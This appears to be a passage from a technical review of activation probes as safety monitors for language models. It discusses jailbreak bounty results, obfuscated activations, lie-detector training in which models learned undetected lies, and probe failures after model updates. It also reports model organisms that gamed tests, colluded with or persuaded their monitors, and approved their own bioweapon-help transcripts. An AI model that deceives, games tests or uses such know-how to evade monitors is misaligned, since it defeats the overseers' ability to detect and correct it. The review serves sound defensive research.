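Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. None of them found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in that much detail.

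The final system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but one vulnerability is too few to establish that it is the most robust. If it were as vulnerable as the cascade of two language models, 198,000 attempts would expose 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none nearly half the time. Its true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.028 per thousand attempts, above the oldest system's measured rate. The test also provides little evidence about a probe on its own, because the decision on every exchange the probe flagged also depended on a language model.

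A universal jailbreak may exist even if participants in a bounty programme don't find one. Participants found none for the cascade of two language models, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Attacks that get past a monitor can still make the model's answers less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. Two attacks of a kind that had worked against the oldest system reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%. This difference is a concern because an attacker may find another attack that reduces accuracy less.

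### People who can change the model

Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the probe out, so a probe only protects a service that its operator controls. Even there, employees, suppliers and some customers may be able to change the model. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) assume that such an attacker knows the probe, its layer and its threshold, but they don't show that anyone has this access.

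People who can change a model can make its activations look harmless to a probe while the model still behaves dangerously. These are known as obfuscated activations. A low probe reading is therefore weak evidence that a model from an untrusted source is safe. Against this attack, restricting who can change the weights matters more than improving the probe.

### Training against a lie detector

A developer might also use a probe to decide which behaviour to reward. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested whether this makes a model honest or teaches it to lie undetected. It used 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question. In one, a finance chief asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened, and the assistant either admits or denies that the app recommended unsuitable content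 to children.

They trained a linear lie detector on 5% of the examples, using activations from Llama 3.1 8B, then used it to help simulated raters label the rest. The raters preferred lies unless the detector exposed them. A truthful answer was worth 1, a lie that the detector caught −1, and a lie that it missed 2. If the detector's recall is r, a model that can't tell which lies will be caught earns an average of

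2(1 − r) − r = 2 − 3r

for lying. This is more than the 1 it earns for telling the truth only if r is below one third. However, models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out its own answers and learns from their rewards, lied more than 85% of the time once recall fell below roughly 70% to 75%. They had learned to tell the kinds of lies that the detector missed.

| Training method | Detector's recall | Answers that were lies |
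|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 95% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 93% |
| Learning from fixed pairs of answers | 82% | 15% |

Learning from fixed pairs gives a model little opportunity to discover which lies go undetected, and it kept the share of lies below 25% at realistic detector recall. Penalising a model for moving away from an honest reference model also helped. At a recall of about 68%, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers.

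The detector read the activations of the original model, not those of the model in training. The trained models therefore evaded it by changing what they wrote, and the experiment doesn't show whether they would also have learned to change their activations. Many of their lies still scored higher than truthful answers, but not high enough to cross the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms.

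### Training that never targeted the probe

A probe can also fail when nobody trains against it. Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. Jayabahu reports that the AUROC of their probes on data from other domains fell to an average of 0.376 across four models, although the training had never optimised against the probe. The results varied widely (standard deviation 0.261).

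As Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals showed, an AUROC below 0.5 doesn't prove that the model has stopped representing the truth. But an operator can't fix the problem by reversing the score unless labelled examples show that the ranking has flipped.

*Honesty Is a Race* (Taufeeque et al., 2026) found that refitting probes on the trained model helped some but not others. A refitted probe for the training task itself still separated code that cheated from honest code, but refitted probes for deception in general did much worse. Red teams therefore have a reason to collect new examples from the developer's training tasks, as well as keeping a general contrast set.

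*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* argues more optimistically that ordinary reinforcement learning is less likely to teach a model to evade probes than to evade text monitors, because rewards act directly on what the model writes and only indirectly on its activations, and because suppressing an existing representation tends to make the model less capable. In its own experiments, FAR.AI found surprisingly little optimisation against probes. This is compatible with the drop in AUROC, because training can move activations away from those the probe was trained on without rewarding the model for hiding anything.

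Simple probes, including an unmodified attack direction, may be especially fragile. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), linear probes that averaged over tokens or read only the last one were highly sensitive to response length and became easy to evade as responses grew longer during training. The researchers switched to a probe that learns which tokens matter.

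### Thresholds that stop working

A probe can keep ranking cases correctly even after its original threshold has become useless. Suppose harmless cases score 0 on average and dangerous ones 3, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and the operator sets the threshold at 2.33. If every score then shifts by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but the share of each group above the threshold changes.

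| Shift | AUROC | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 1% | 75% |
| Up by 1 | 0.98 | 9% | 95% |
| Down by 1 | 0.98 | 0.04% | 37% |

Even a prompt may cause such a shift. In *You Can't Escape Your Own Activations*, Das, Ponde and colleagues (2026) made colluding agents aware that they were being monitored. Rose and colleagues report that probes trained on NARCBench's committee decisions still ranked the agents nearly as well, but that recall at a fixed threshold could drop sharply.

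Shire and Kim found the same pattern when they replaced the model underneath a probe. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, and applied both unchanged to a later version of the model. In 10 of 18 comparisons the false-positive rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by more than half. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. These were the most extreme cases in each direction:

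| Update | AUROC | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base model to chat model | 0.917 to 0.911 | 1% to 15% | 40% to 79% |
| Mistral 7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.978 to 0.973 | Fell by more than 90% | 74% to 37% |

The second update is more worrying for an operator, because it halved the probe's recall. Some updates are less disruptive; for example, four late training steps on two other chat models changed the false-positive rate by less than a quarter.

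The subject of the training matters too. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral on general instructions, the false-positive rate at the worst layer rose to about one and a half times its target. After fine-tuning on a safety dataset, it rose to between 10 and 21 times the target. So safety training may be particularly likely to make a monitor for harmful requests less reliable.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that a probe's ranking often gets worse too. He froze probes for two small models and tested them after twelve kinds of update to the models. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in less than 4% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Across all updates, probes for personal information had drops this large most often, in 57% of cases, compared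 with 36% for harmfulness probes.

It isn't clear why Duan found much larger drops in AUROC than Shire and Kim did. His probes used the last token at six fixed layers, while theirs averaged over tokens at the layer that had worked best. Shire and Kim also saw AUROC fall further at other layers, by as much as 0.11.

### Keeping probes out of training

The simplest way to avoid teaching a model to evade a probe is not to reward the model for low scores, but developers can do this by accident. Cundy and Gleave point out that showing human raters a probe's alarms has the same effect as building the probe into the labelling process, because the raters will mark down the lies it catches and reward the ones it misses. Anthropic sometimes fixed problems that its probes had revealed in Claude Fable 5. Repeating such fixes until the probe no longer flags anything could favour a model whose remaining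 problems the probe can't detect, although the pressure is much weaker than in training directly against the probe.

People disagree about whether developers should use probes in training. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses them to reward factually correct claims, which are expensive to check in other ways. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* argues that if developers train on a monitor's output, a probe is a better choice than a monitor of the model's written reasoning. In the discussion of *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals*, a critic objects that developers need to keep interpretability tools out of training so they can use them to test whether alignment has worked.

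A probe's reliability also seems to depend on how training uses its score. *Honesty Is a Race* cites work in which a probe stayed largely reliable when its score influenced training, as long as no gradient passed through the probe. With a gradient, the training algorithm can calculate how to change each weight to lower the score, whereas a reward only indicates which outputs did well.

As a compromise, developers can train with some probes and hold others back for monitoring, but training can damage the held-out probes too. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* reports preliminary experiments in which training against a text monitor sometimes made a deception probe worse, and vice versa. A developer who relies on a held-out probe should therefore test it on known examples of deception after training.

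Keeping an attack direction out of training seems the better default when it is meant to warn of dangerous intent. The operator has few real examples of such intent, so if the probe's score fell, it would be hard to tell whether the model had become safer or the probe less useful.

### Updating the probe with the model

An operator can detect most threshold problems by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and counting how many the probe flags. In Shire and Kim's first set of updates, across all the layers they tested, this count caught 94% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, while a check based on large drops in AUROC caught 2%. The count gave a false warning in 11% of the other cases.

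Resetting the threshold on the same stored prompts brought the false-positive rate back to within 2% of its target in all nine comparisons that tested this method. Recall after the reset ranged from 35% to 72%, and in most cases it was about the same as before the update or higher. The reset needs no new labels, but the operator should control who can edit the stored prompts.

If the ranking has worsened, the probe itself needs refitting. In a sample of Duan's cases, retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the updates had mostly moved the information instead of erasing it. A red team that has kept the texts in its contrast set can run them through the new model and recompute the direction. It should then compare the old and new probes on the same deceptive examples, since the failures of Jayabahu's refitted probes did not show up in tests on honest conversations.

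Duan also repaired probes without labels. He ran the same texts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the original probe to the mapped activations. This recovered at least half of the lost AUROC in all 111 cases that needed repair, which is a fairly lenient standard for success. But when Shire and Kim tried two versions of this repair with the original threshold, one missed the target false-positive rate by a factor of more than 1.5 in every comparison. So the operator should reset the threshold last, after any change to the probe.

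### Using several detectors

A second monitor helps less against attackers the more its misses overlap with the first one's. If the preferred Gemini probe and Gemini Flash missed rewritten requests independently, 8.8% would get past both, but if the probe also missed every request that Flash missed, 20.7% would. Flagging a request when either monitor flags it also combines their false alarms, which could reach 21% on harmless security questions.

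A cascade doesn't offer the same protection, since an attacker only has to get past its first stage. The operator can reduce this risk by sending a small random sample of low-scoring conversations to the language model as well. This won't stop most individual attacks, but it may reveal a kind of attack that the probe keeps missing.

Several probes on the same model are a weaker safeguard than they appear, because a single update can shift all of their scores at once. Such a shift can't affect a text monitor, which doesn't depend on the monitored model's activations. But a text monitor can collude with the model it monitors or be persuaded by it, as two of FAR.AI's model organisms illustrate. One judged transcripts accurately but always approved its own when they contained help with biological weapons. The other wrote programs that only handled the test case, and persuaded a weaker model to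 accept them. A linear probe can't collude or be persuaded, which is a good reason to run one alongside the text monitor even if the text monitor is more accurate on average.
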